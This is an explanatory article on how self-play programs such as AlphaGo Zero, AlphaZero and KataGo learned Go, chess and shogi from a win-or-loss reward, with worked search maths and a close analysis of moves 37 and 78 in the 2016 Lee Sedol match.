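# Superhuman game strategies discovered by self-play under a fixed win objective

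## The games, the programs and the win-or-loss signal

Between 2016 and 2019, a few developers built computer programs that play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any human. The programs learned mostly by playing against themselves. With one partial exception, the developers rewarded them only for winning. Some of the moves the programs learned contradicted what experts had taught for generations, and strong players have been studying those moves ever since.

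### The games

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but they can be captured. The empty points directly next to a stone or connected group of stones are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the stone or group is removed. A group that surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe, or "alive", because the opponent would have to fill both, and a stone placed in either can't survive while the other is open. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is "dead", even while its stones are still on the board. Much of the fighting in a game is about which groups will live. The ko rule stops the players from repeating a position forever.

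The game ends when both players pass. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes the scoring that programs use. Each player scores one for every point they occupy or surround at the end, and the second player gets a bonus, the komi, which is typically 7.5 points. The half point rules out a tie. When the players are badly matched, the weaker one takes Black and starts with handicap stones, which are extra stones on the board before White's first move.

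In chess and shogi, the pieces start on the board and each kind moves differently. The aim is to trap the enemy king, not to hold more of the board as in Go. Strong chess players often draw. In shogi, players can return pieces they capture to the board as their own, so the armies don't shrink over the game as they do in chess. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out that Go suits image-style neural networks better than chess or shogi does, because its rules are the same at every point of the board. In chess, a pawn has special moves on particular ranks and a queen can cross the whole board in one turn.

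Chess, shogi and Go are all far too large to solve by trying everything. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives about $10^{47}$ possible positions for chess and $10^{71}$ for shogi, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives roughly $10^{170}$ for Go. Chess programmers handled this by writing down what grandmasters know, such as what a rook is worth or how exposed a king is, and combining it with very fast search. IBM's Deep Blue used this approach to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Nobody managed to write down such knowledge for Go, where the value of a loose cluster of stones depends on everything else on the board, so a program had to learn that judgement from finished games, either human ones or its own.

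### What the programs have in common

Each program contains two predictors. The policy network is a neural network that takes a position and gives every legal move a probability. The value network takes a position and predicts the result of the game. (In AlphaGo they were separate networks; in the later programs they are two outputs of a single one.)

The programs combine these networks with Monte Carlo tree search (tree search for short), which looks ahead through possible continuations. From the current position, the search follows promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, applies the networks there, and uses the new estimate to update its estimates for the moves that led there. Each pass is called a visit, or in some papers a "simulation" or "playout", and the number of visits per move measures how much a program looks ahead. A move's prior probability is the probability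 the policy network gives it before any search.

Search makes the programs much stronger. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero's network without search, always playing the move to which the network gave the highest prior probability, and it reached a rating of 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, the program reached 5,185.

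Those ratings are on the Elo scale, which turns rating differences into expected scores. In its usual form, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

so that a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of the time. It works in the other direction too: when the Go program KataGo won 239 of 400 games against a rival called ELF OpenGo, Wu converted the result into a lead of 69 points. Elo gives each player a single number, though, and a single number can't express a circle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. That limitation matters later on.

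In self-play, a program generates its own training data by playing games against copies of itself. The rules determine the winner at the end of each game, and the training procedure then labels every position in the game with +1 if the player to move won, −1 if that player lost, and 0 for a draw. This label is the win-or-loss signal. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) estimates that a game of Go has around 150 moves, with about 250 choices at each. All of those moves are labeled from a single result, which doesn't show which of them deserved credit.

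"Superhuman" here means stronger than the best human players in ordinary games, but not unbeatable. Some of the evidence for the label is direct. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. The evidence for AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero is indirect, because DeepMind's published matches set them against other programs, which had beaten people or were plainly stronger than them. If A beats B and B beats the human champion, A is presumably stronger than the champion. That inference is reasonable for ordinary play, but it assumes that playing strength is transitive.

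### From AlphaGo to KataGo

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the program. AlphaGo had several versions. One beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a stronger one beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

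By Dean's account, DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network to imitate about 30 million moves by strong players on an online Go server. On its own, this network won 11% of its games against Pachi, an older open-source program. The network then played over a million games against earlier versions of itself, and a learning rule made its choices more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. The improved network won 85% of its games against Pachi. DeepMind then had it play another 30 million games against itself and trained the value network to predict their results.

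The finished AlphaGo program still relied on human games. Its search used the imitation network, rather than the one improved by self-play, to suggest which moves to consider. AlphaGo is therefore a mixed case, including the version that played the famous move 37 against Lee Sedol. Its initial selection of plausible moves came from human play, while the win-or-loss signal shaped its estimates of who was ahead.

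AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Its training algorithm was nearly the same as AlphaGo Zero's, but it started from human data and used handcrafted features of the position.

AlphaGo Zero, later in 2017, was the clean break. DeepMind started the network from random settings, showed it no human games, and rewarded it with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, the company's announcement, describe it as skipping the step in which earlier versions had trained on thousands of amateur and professional games. Silver and colleagues also list what people did still supply:

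- the rules, including which moves are legal and how to score a finished game
- a network whose input has the shape of the 19 × 19 board
- the fact that a Go position means the same thing after a rotation or reflection, or (komi aside) with the colours swapped.

They did not even forbid a player from filling in its own eyes, a nearly always terrible move that programmers had ruled out by hand in previous programs. People also supplied the search settings, using an automatic tuning procedure, but those settings contain no advice about how to play Go.

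AlphaZero is DeepMind's generalisation of the same method to chess and shogi. It dropped the use of board rotations and reflections, which chess doesn't allow. To account for draws, it scores outcomes as −1, 0 or +1, and its network predicts the average outcome, whereas AlphaGo Zero's predicted the chance of winning. A prediction of 0 in chess can therefore mean a certain draw or an unsettled position that either side might win. DeepMind trained a separate copy from scratch for each of chess, shogi and Go, using no human games.

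The two published sets of AlphaZero results differ. Silver and colleagues reported in their December 2017 preprint that AlphaZero overtook the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo after 8 hours of training. In *AlphaZero*, the account DeepMind published with the final paper a year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) gave 30 hours for the same milestone. The later matches were also longer and ran under different time limits.

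DeepMind released neither the code nor the trained networks, so others had to rebuild them. Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero, which its project page describes as a "fairly faithful reimplementation" of AlphaGo Zero. The page estimates that redoing the training on ordinary hardware would take about 1,700 years, so the project relied on volunteers who donated time on their graphics processors. Leela Zero learned from wins and losses and not from human games, but Wu notes that at various points it trained on data from the stronger networks of ELF OpenGo in addition to its own games.

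ELF OpenGo was an attempt by Facebook's AI research group to reproduce AlphaGo Zero. Tian and Zitnick announced it in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (May 2018) and published the code and model. It used the same win-or-loss reward as AlphaGo Zero and no human games. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) reports that the project used 2,000 graphics processors and 20 million self-play games.

KataGo has been the main research tool since. David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street wrote it and published the method in 2019. His main run reached superhuman strength from random play, with no outside data, in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Part of this efficiency came from training the network to predict not only the winner of each finished game but also the final margin and which player ends up owning each point of the board. These extra predictions carry no reward, but they help the network learn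 where on the board a game went wrong, which it can't learn from the bare result. Wu also supplied a few hand-made features, including liberties and ladders (chases that end in capture).

KataGo is also the partial exception on reward. To make it more useful for reviewing human games and for handicap play, Wu had the search maximise the usual +1 or −1 plus a second term for the margin:

$$u_{\text{score}} = c \cdot \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

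Here $x$ is the final margin in points, $x_0$ the margin the network predicts at the start of the search, $b$ the width of the board, and $c$ a weight, 0.5 at first and 0.4 after two days. The term stays between $-c$ and $+c$, so any win still outscores any loss. On a full-size board, with $c$ at 0.4, finishing ten points better than predicted adds about 0.12, as much as a six-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning. KataGo can therefore accept a slightly lower chance of winning in exchange for points, which a program with a pure win-or-loss reward has no reason to do.

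Later KataGo networks also used a small amount of data from outside self-play. For the networks in KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, the developers used some human and other outside material (between 5% and 10%) as starting positions or hints for self-play games, though KataGo still played every move of those games itself. A public training run that began in November 2020 continued this practice, and has since gathered more than 73 million games, according to KataGo's training site. From December 2022, the run also included positions that people had written by hand in response to attacks on the program, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. These additions don't make KataGo an imitator of human play, but they do make a surprising move from a recent KataGo network weaker evidence about self-play alone than one from AlphaGo Zero.

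### What "fixed objective" means

People set the rules and the reward for all these programs before training starts. DeepMind, for instance, trained AlphaGo Zero under Tromp-Taylor, a computer scoring rule, because the usual human conventions give no clear result when a game stops before the borders are settled. The official test games used Chinese rules. For KataGo, Wu chose to vary the komi, the board size and some details of the rules at random from game to game.

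Other things do change during training. The value network's estimate of a position may reverse from one day to the next, but that estimate only predicts the reward and can't alter it. A program that loses from a position it rated as winning still gets −1. The program also plays both sides, so as it improves, the training games change and its opponent gets stronger at the same rate.

The reward therefore does not depend on style. A move that a teacher would criticize counts the same as a textbook move if both lead to a win, which leaves room for play that no human would have suggested. This raises the question of whether the programs found ideas that people had lacked or mostly calculated familiar ones more accurately.

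The reward also carries little information about how a program would fare against someone who plays very differently, because in training it plays near copies of itself. Wang and colleagues trained opponents that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games when it ran at superhuman settings, yet those opponents lose to amateurs. Strong play in the kind of game a program trained on therefore doesn't guarantee strong play outside it.

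## How training and search arrive at a move people would not play

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn in a loop. The network guides a tree search, the search picks the moves of a self-play game, and training then adjusts the network to match both the search's move probabilities and the result of the game. A move that no strong player would consider can start with a tiny probability from the network and become the program's first choice, provided the search examines it at least once.

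### The training loop

Silver and colleagues set out the loop in the AlphaGo Zero paper, and AlphaZero uses it with small changes. For a position $s$, it goes like this:

1. The position enters the neural network, along with the seven positions before it, because Go forbids repetition and the stones alone don't show which moves are legal. The network returns $p$, a list with one probability for each move, and $v$, a prediction of the result for the player to move, between −1 and +1.
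2. The tree search runs from $s$. In training, AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 visits per move and AlphaZero 800. The search returns $\pi$, a second list of move probabilities, based on how many visits each move received.
3. The program chooses a move using $\pi$ and repeats the process from the next position. When the game ends, the rules give the result $z$, the win-or-loss signal for the player to move at $s$.
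4. The training procedure stores $s$, $\pi$ and $z$ for every position of the game. It then trains the network on positions drawn at random from recent games (the latest 500,000 in AlphaGo Zero).

Training means changing the network's parameters, written $\theta$, to make the following quantity, the loss, smaller:

$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $(z-v)^2$ is the squared error of the predicted result. The term $\pi^{\top}\log p$ is the sum, over all moves, of the move's search probability times the logarithm of its network probability. Its negative is smallest when $p$ equals $\pi$, so minimising it trains the network to imitate the search. The last term is the sum of the squared parameters times a small constant $c$ (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero), which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

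A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, controls how visit counts become the move probabilities $\pi$. Each move's probability is proportional to its visit count raised to the power $1/\tau$. At $\tau = 1$, a move with 5% of the visits gets a probability of 5%. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the most-visited move's probability approaches 100%.

### How one result becomes a judgement about a single move

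The result $z$ appears only in the squared error. It trains the prediction $v$ and doesn't directly reward any move.

The result of a single game is an unreliable label for its positions. If a player blunders on move 40 but wins because the opponent blunders on move 90, the position after the first blunder counts as a win for the player who made it. Other games correct for this. Suppose the training data contain 100 positions that the network can't tell apart, and the player to move won 70 of those games. The $v$ that minimises the squared error is the average result, 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which corresponds to a 70% chance of winning. Over many games, $v$ comes to approximate the average result of similar positions at the program's current standard of play.

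The search compares moves by the value of the positions they lead to. If the network values the positions after one move at 0.4 and those after another at 0.1, both from the same player's side, the search favours the first, even though nobody labelled either move as good or bad.

The labels have to come from many separate games for this to work. Silver and colleagues explain in their 2016 paper that successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result. When they trained the original AlphaGo's value network on complete human games, it memorised the outcomes. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. When they trained it on 30 million positions instead, each from a different self-play game, the two errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

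At the start of training, $v$ is close to noise, except when a visit reaches the end of a game and the program gets the true result from the rules. Predictions presumably become reliable first for positions near the end, then for earlier ones, as the search connects them to later positions that the network can already evaluate accurately.

### Which moves the search examines

At every position on its way down the tree, a visit takes the move with the highest score:

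$$Q + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

- $Q$ is the move's average value so far, meaning the mean of the network's predictions for all the positions that visits have reached through it. (In KataGo, it also includes the small score term.)
- $P$ is the move's prior probability.
- $N$ is the number of visits that all moves from this position have received together.
- $n$ is the number of visits this move has received.
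- $c$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores. It has nothing to do with the $c$ in the loss.

The term after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that have a high prior probability from the policy network or that the search has rarely visited. It shrinks each time the search visits the move and grows slowly while the search visits other moves. The prior probabilities largely determine which moves the search visits early on, while the values matter more later.

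Using an average for $Q$ was unusual in chess. According to *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, the strongest chess programs before AlphaZero were hand-tuned. They used minimax search, which values a position by the best line for each side. In the AlphaZero preprint, Silver and colleagues argue that minimax carries the largest evaluation errors up to the move being considered, while errors tend to cancel in an average. The drawback of averaging is that weak replies also count until the visits concentrate on the strong ones.

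An example shows how much the prior matters. Values run from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is an even game, and $c$ is 1.5. A familiar move has a prior of 0.6 and a value of 0.52, and has received every visit so far. An untried move has a prior of 0.01. It has no average value yet, so the program has to assume one, here 0.45.

After 50 visits, the familiar move scores about 0.64 and the untried one 0.56, so the search stays with the familiar move. After 110 visits, $\sqrt{N}$ is about 10.5 and the scores are

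$$0.52 + 1.5 \times 0.6 \times \frac{10.5}{111} \approx 0.605 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.45 + 1.5 \times 0.01 \times 10.5 \approx 0.607$$

The untried move is now just ahead and gets its first visit.

With a prior of 0.0001 (the 1 in 10,000 usually quoted for AlphaGo's move 37), the search first visits the move after about 230,000 simulations. By then the familiar move's own bonus has almost vanished, so the untried move's bonus has to make up the whole 0.07 difference in value. That requires $\sqrt{N}$ to reach roughly $0.07/(1.5 \times 0.0001)$. For very small priors, the number of simulations needed therefore grows with the inverse square of the prior, so a prior ten times smaller requires about a hundred times more simulations.

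The value assumed for untried moves also matters. AlphaGo Zero sets it to 0 on a scale from −1 to +1, which corresponds to 0.5 in this example.

| Prior of the untried move | First visit if its assumed value is 0.45 | First visit if its assumed value is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | after about 110 visits | after about 70 visits |
| 0.0001 | after about 230,000 visits | after about 28,500 visits |

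In a real search, other moves take some of the visits too, so these numbers only show the scale of the effect.

Once the search has visited the new move, the network's prediction replaces the assumed value. If the move has a prior of 0.01 and the network values the resulting position at 0.40, the search doesn't try the move again until about visit 465. If the network values the position at 0.60 and later visits confirm that, the new move overtakes the familiar one after about 490 total visits. By the end of a 1,600-visit search, it has received about 72% of the visits.

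### Why imitating the search improves play

In that last case, the network gave the new move a probability of 1% and the search gave it 72%. The familiar move had 0.6 in $p$ and 0.28 in $\pi$, so the policy part of the loss is about 3.46. It would fall to 0.59 if the network matched the search exactly. Training moves the network toward that match, so the next time a similar position comes up, the new move starts with one of the highest probabilities. The search no longer needs a hundred visits to find the move and can use them to examine the play that follows.

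Silver and colleagues describe this as a form of policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between evaluating the current way of playing and improving it. The search improves play because moves chosen from $\pi$ are usually much stronger than moves chosen from $p$. The results of the games then train $v$ to evaluate the stronger play, and a better $v$ improves the next search.

There is a mathematical reason to expect improvement. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, show that the shares of visits approximate the probabilities $y$ that maximise

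$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P, y), \qquad \lambda = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{A + N}$$

where $a$ runs over the legal moves, $A$ is how many there are, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far $y$ departs from the prior probabilities. In words, the search looks for the highest average value but pays a penalty for leaving the prior. If $y$ simply equals the prior, the penalty is zero. The best $y$ therefore can't have a lower average value than the prior, or the search would do better by staying put. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) gives this optimum an intuitive reading: it is essentially the set of probabilities at which every move has the same search score.

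The argument guarantees improvement only by the search's own estimates. If $Q$ is wrong, the network learns to imitate a mistake. DeepMind protected AlphaGo Zero against bad updates by playing each new version against the current best for 400 games. The new version was used to generate training games only if it won more than 55% of the match. DeepMind dropped this test for AlphaZero, which always generates its self-play games with the latest network, so the test evidently wasn't essential.

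In the formula, the prior's influence also shrinks as the search grows. For large searches, $\lambda$ falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving that influence takes about four times as many visits.

### What lets unlikely moves through

In training, DeepMind adds random noise to the prior probabilities at the root of the search, meaning the position where the program has to move. AlphaGo Zero uses

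$$P = 0.75\,p + 0.25\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is a random list of probabilities drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03. With a parameter that small, most of the noise lands on a few moves and the rest get almost nothing. On a nearly empty Go board, this works out at about seven moves per search that gain a percentage point or more, a different handful each time. The AlphaZero preprint gives larger parameters for games with fewer legal moves, 0.15 for shogi and 0.3 for chess.

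Without the noise, a training search of 1,600 visits would never reach the move with a prior of 0.0001. The noise raises that prior to at least 0.01 in about one search in fifty, and the search will then usually examine the move. If the move is bad, the search soon finds that its value is low and spends its visits elsewhere, so trying it does little harm. AlphaGo Zero's first training run included 4.9 million games over three days, so even rare chances came up often.

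For the first 30 moves of each training game, AlphaGo Zero doesn't always play the move its search visited most. It sets the temperature to 1 and picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, so a move with 5% of the visits gets played one time in 20. Training the value network on the results of these games can correct its initial estimates of the positions that follow such moves.

In a match, the program plays its most-visited move, and an unlikely move is chosen mainly when the search is larger. AlphaGo Zero's training searches ran at about 4,000 visits a second, and at that rate 230,000 visits take just under a minute. That would be far too slow for millions of training games, but a match with two hours per player allows enough time for it on some moves. The program also keeps the relevant part of the search tree after each move, so it doesn't start every search from nothing.

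### What keeps them out

Low priors also make the search feasible, because a program that examined every strange move thoroughly would have little time left for the plausible ones. In its match against Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, partly because the policy network steered it away from most legal moves.

The loop can make a low prior permanent. Grill and colleagues point out that the search can improve its estimate only for moves it has visited at least once. A move with no visits gets a probability of 0 in $\pi$, so training lowers its prior further and the next search is even less likely to reach it. They found that AlphaZero's search does poorly when it has few visits compared with the number of legal moves, and that replacing the visit shares with the exact optimum helped most in those cases. They tested this on Atari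 games and continuous control tasks, so it isn't direct evidence about Go or chess.

The noise only partly solves the problem, because it is added only at the root. An unlikely reply three moves into a variation keeps its low prior, and the position where it arises gets only a fraction of the total visits. The program might therefore misjudge a sequence because the crucial move, for either side, had too low a prior to be examined.

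Self-play also limits what the value network learns, because the training games rarely include positions that neither copy of the program would aim for. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to find and fix easily discovered weaknesses, but there may still be whole kinds of position that it hardly ever produces.

### How the AlphaGo of 2016 differed

The original AlphaGo used nearly the same selection rule, but its priors came from a policy network trained on human games. That network predicted the expert's move in 57.0% of positions it hadn't seen. A low prior in AlphaGo therefore meant that strong human players would rarely choose the move, whereas in AlphaGo Zero it meant that the program's own earlier searches rarely favoured it.

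When Silver and colleagues improved a copy of the policy network through self-play, they used the result more directly than AlphaGo Zero does. After each game, the training rule changed the network's parameters $\rho$ in proportion to

$$z_t\,\frac{\partial \log p(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}$$

for every move $a_t$ played in position $s_t$. The rule therefore treats the winner's blunders and brilliant moves alike, and only repetition over many games separates them. DeepMind picked each opponent at random from the earlier versions, to keep the network from adapting too closely to its latest self.

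The improved network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of games when both played without search, but AlphaGo played better when the imitation network guided its search. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the improved network concentrates on the single best one. They didn't test this, but it fits the selection rule, under which a confident policy network leaves few visits for the alternatives. AlphaGo Zero's network learns from the whole distribution of visits when the temperature is 1, which preserves some of that variety.

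Besides using its separate value network, AlphaGo judged positions in a second way, by playing them out quickly to the end. For these fast playouts, DeepMind trained a much simpler policy that matched the expert's move only 24.2% of the time but needed 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds. The search combined the two judgements:

$$V = (1-\lambda)\,v + \lambda z$$

Here $z$ is the result of the playout and $\lambda$ is its weight (not the $\lambda$ of Grill and colleagues). The version with $\lambda = 0.5$, which weighted the value network and the playout equally, won at least 95% of games against versions with other settings, including the value network alone and playouts alone. The value network approximated the results of games between strong players, while the playouts followed weak play but reached an actual final score.

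AlphaGo Zero removed the playouts. In Silver and colleagues' tests for the AlphaGo Zero paper, merging the policy and value networks slightly reduced move-prediction accuracy but raised playing strength by around 600 Elo. They attribute the gain partly to faster computation, but mainly to the network having to learn one internal description of the position that works for both predicting moves and judging who is ahead.

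The version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol was between the two designs. It kept the human-trained policy network and the playouts, but DeepMind trained its value network on fast games played by the whole program, including search, and repeated this several times. The value network's estimates of who was winning therefore came from stronger play than the policy network could produce alone. The policy network gave a low prior probability to moves that people rarely chose, so the program played such a move only if the value network and the playouts rated it highly enough to overcome that prior.

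## Move 37, move 78 and the 2016 match

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. Two moves became famous: AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2, which AlphaGo won, and Lee's move 78 in game 4, which Lee won. People cite the same figure, 1 in 10,000, for both moves and often misread it.

The match had five games under Chinese rules, with a komi of 7.5 points. Each player had two hours, followed by three 60-second overtime periods. Few people expected AlphaGo to win. Chris Maddison, who worked on the program, recalled in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that professionals had studied its games against Fan Hui and gave it a 5 to 10% chance in each game against Lee. Even at 10% per game, its chance of winning at least three of the five would have been less than 1%. AlphaGo won four games, all by resignation.

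### The shoulder hit in game 2

AlphaGo played Black in game 2. After 36 moves, most of the stones were near the corners and edges, and the centre was empty. Lee had just placed a stone on the fourth line from the right edge to support two White stones further up. AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line, diagonally next to Lee's new stone.

Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it toward the edge. The usual target is a stone on the third line. If the defender replies by pushing along that line, they enclose two lines of points at the edge and the attacker gets a wall facing the centre, which most players consider a fair trade. A defender on the fourth line can enclose three lines. Traditional teaching held that this was too much certain territory to give up for uncertain influence in the centre.

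Michael Redmond, the American professional commentating in English, placed move 37 on his demonstration board and then moved the stone somewhere else. A commenter on *What was so great about Move 37*, a question posted to the forum LessWrong in 2025, recalls that Redmond thought the person entering the moves had made a mistake. Fan Hui first called it "not a human move" and then repeatedly called it beautiful. Lee took more than 12 minutes to respond according to Dean, and nearly 15 according to the LessWrong post. He later said that he had thought of AlphaGo as a probability calculator until he saw this move, and added, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

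Lee answered the shoulder hit by pushing up on the fifth line, directly beside the Black stone. AlphaGo extended toward the centre, Lee jumped ahead, and AlphaGo left the area to play in the lower left. In his review of the game, the professional An Younggil called the shoulder hit "rare and intriguing" and Lee's counter "exquisite".

The stone AlphaGo played at move 37 later became useful. At move 63, AlphaGo added a stone directly below Lee's fourth-line stone, which turned its two stones there into a solid row of three. A fight that had begun in the lower left was spreading into the centre, and by move 112 only one empty point separated Lee's stones in that fight from the row that move 37 had started. This is presumably why people credit AlphaGo with foreseeing all of this, though a stone near the centre will often end up close to a later fight.

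### What "1 in 10,000" measures

After the move, DeepMind's engineers looked up the program's estimate of the probability that a human would play there, which was about 1 in 10,000. Dean traces the figure to the policy network that DeepMind trained to imitate human moves, using about 160,000 games from an online server. The players were ranked 6 to 9 dan, which on that server mostly means strong amateurs. The figure therefore estimates how often such a player would choose this move in this position.

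Move 37's low prior probability was the imitation network's estimate of how likely a strong player was to choose it, not a measure of the move's quality or AlphaGo's chance of winning. AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning with the value network and fast playouts. The imitation network also gave low probabilities to bad moves, because strong players avoid them. With 325 empty points on the board, many hopeless moves probably had a prior as low as move 37's.

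The 1 in 10,000 figure is the probability of one particular move, so people can play moves with this rating much more often than once in 10,000 turns. Suppose 300 of the 325 empty points each had a probability of 1 in 10,000. A strong player would then choose one of those 300 points about 3% of the time, or several times in a long game. This is an upper limit, because many of the points would have been rated lower. Even so, playing a move with this rating is much less remarkable than a 1 in 10,000 event. Move 37 stood out because it had this rating and was also good.

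### How AlphaGo came to play it

Because AlphaGo's search took its prior probabilities from the imitation network, move 37 started with almost no share of the search. In the earlier worked example, a move with this prior got its first visit only after 28,500 to 230,000 visits to the alternatives. AlphaGo had the hardware for searches of that size. *The Economist* reported that it used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics processors for the match. Maddison told the University of Toronto that the search begins with human-like preferences but can "overwhelm that bias" when it finds moves with better outcomes.

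Move 37 probably depended more on judgment than on deep calculation. In a reply to *What was so great about Move 37*, KataGo's main developer, David Wu, wrote that there was no tactical problem to solve around the stone and that the shapes that could result from it were obvious. He said the hard part was judging whether those shapes would be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves, and he doubts that any person or program could settle that by calculation alone.

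If he's right, the search mattered mainly because it led AlphaGo to evaluate the move. The positive evaluation had to come from the value network and the playouts. So the win-or-loss signal plausibly contributed to move 37 through the value network, even though AlphaGo partly imitated people. We can't tell from the move alone how much each part contributed.

### What stronger programs make of the move

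DeepMind published commentaries on all five games in September 2016. According to the American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016), Fan Hui wrote them with two other professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, and they include AlphaGo's assessments from during the games. Those assessments record why AlphaGo preferred its moves, but they can't show whether it was right, which is better checked with a stronger program.

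KataGo's verdict is favourable. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a review by a website that analyses games with KataGo, found that the program would first have made another exchange of moves and then played exactly the same shoulder hit. Wu reported in 2025 that a recent KataGo network gave the move a prior probability of about 25% before any search. That is 2,500 times AlphaGo's figure, but the two measure different things. KataGo's prior reflects what its own searches tend to choose, while AlphaGo's reflected what people on a Go server chose. (Recent KataGo networks have also trained on some positions from human games. This game is famous enough that it might be among them, in which case the 25% isn't fully independent evidence.)

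Wu also wrote that move 37 was not the only good move, since both players had other options of about equal value, and that KataGo's evaluation barely changed over that move and the few that followed. Another commenter in the same discussion, who isn't an expert player, used KataGo and found that move 37 was very good but not quite optimal, and that Lee's reply was the best available.

The flat evaluation doesn't show whether move 37 was brilliant. A strong program's estimate already assumes good play from both sides, so even a brilliant move leaves it roughly where it was, and only mistakes shift it much. A move is valuable when there is a large gap between it and the next-best alternative, and Wu's remark about equally good options suggests that the gap here was close to zero. There seems to be no careful published measurement of the gap in points for a stated network and number of visits,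 so whether move 37 is a modern program's first choice probably depends on the version and how long it searches.

### Did move 37 decide the game?

Move 37 is often said to have settled game 2. The Korean newspaper 경향신문 (Kyunghyang Shinmun) repeated the claim in March 2026, adding that the move looked like a mistake at first.

Little evidence supports this. If other moves were about as good, AlphaGo would have had about the same chance of winning without the shoulder hit. The game also lasted another 174 moves, and An thought that control changed hands several times before the endgame. According to *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), Google's log of the match, Yoo Changhyuk, a top-ranked professional who commentated in Korean, blamed Lee's errors in overtime. One viewer wrote in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* that, around move 150, a professional on the American Go Association's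 broadcast was still saying that Lee had made no mistakes, except perhaps in not starting a ko fight.

Lee saw the game differently from An. In the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), he called it a very clear loss and said he had never felt he was leading. That doesn't support the claim either, because if he was behind from the start, move 37 can't have put him behind.

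The best remaining argument for the claim is indirect. Lee spent at least a tenth of his two hours on one reply, and Yoo attributes the defeat to mistakes Lee made later when short of time. The surprise may also have unsettled him. Both explanations are plausible, but neither depends on the quality of the move, since a strange bad move could have taken him just as long to answer.

### Lee's wedge in game 4

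Lee also lost game 3, which decided the match. In game 4 he played White, and AlphaGo was ahead for the first half. At move 78, Lee played a wedge in the centre, placing a stone between two of AlphaGo's to threaten to split them. Professionals called the move "God's Touch". Maddison told the University of Toronto that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of the move being played at one in ten thousand.

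AlphaGo answered badly. It should have attacked the wedge stone from below and threatened to capture it, a reply some commentators found during the game. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports Hassabis's posts from that day, in which he placed the error at move 79. AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning stayed high until around move 87, so it chose several moves using a badly wrong evaluation.

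AlphaGo's play then got visibly worse. In a ko fight, a player has to play somewhere else before recapturing, so it is worth saving ko threats, which are moves the opponent can't ignore. AlphaGo wasted some of its threats by playing them when it had nothing to gain, and Lee answered them. Some observers suggested that these moves would have improved its chances against a copy of itself. Others replied that wasting ko threats doesn't help against any opponent. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

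The low probability explains only part of this. Before Lee played the wedge, a reply with a prior of 1 in 10,000 would have received hardly any visits in AlphaGo's search, so AlphaGo had done almost no work on the position it was about to face. Once the stone was on the board, its prior no longer mattered and AlphaGo could devote its whole search to finding an answer, but it still chose the wrong one. That failure must have come from how it ranked its own replies or how it evaluated the positions after them. Wu describes a weakness of this kind in today's programs, which are at their worst in sharp sequences that need exact calculation, where professionals still occasionally out-calculate them.

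Redmond said in Google's log that move 78, a wedge, was "really brilliant" and enabled Lee to win. But AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) found that KataGo, a later program, would have kept a comfortable lead after that move.

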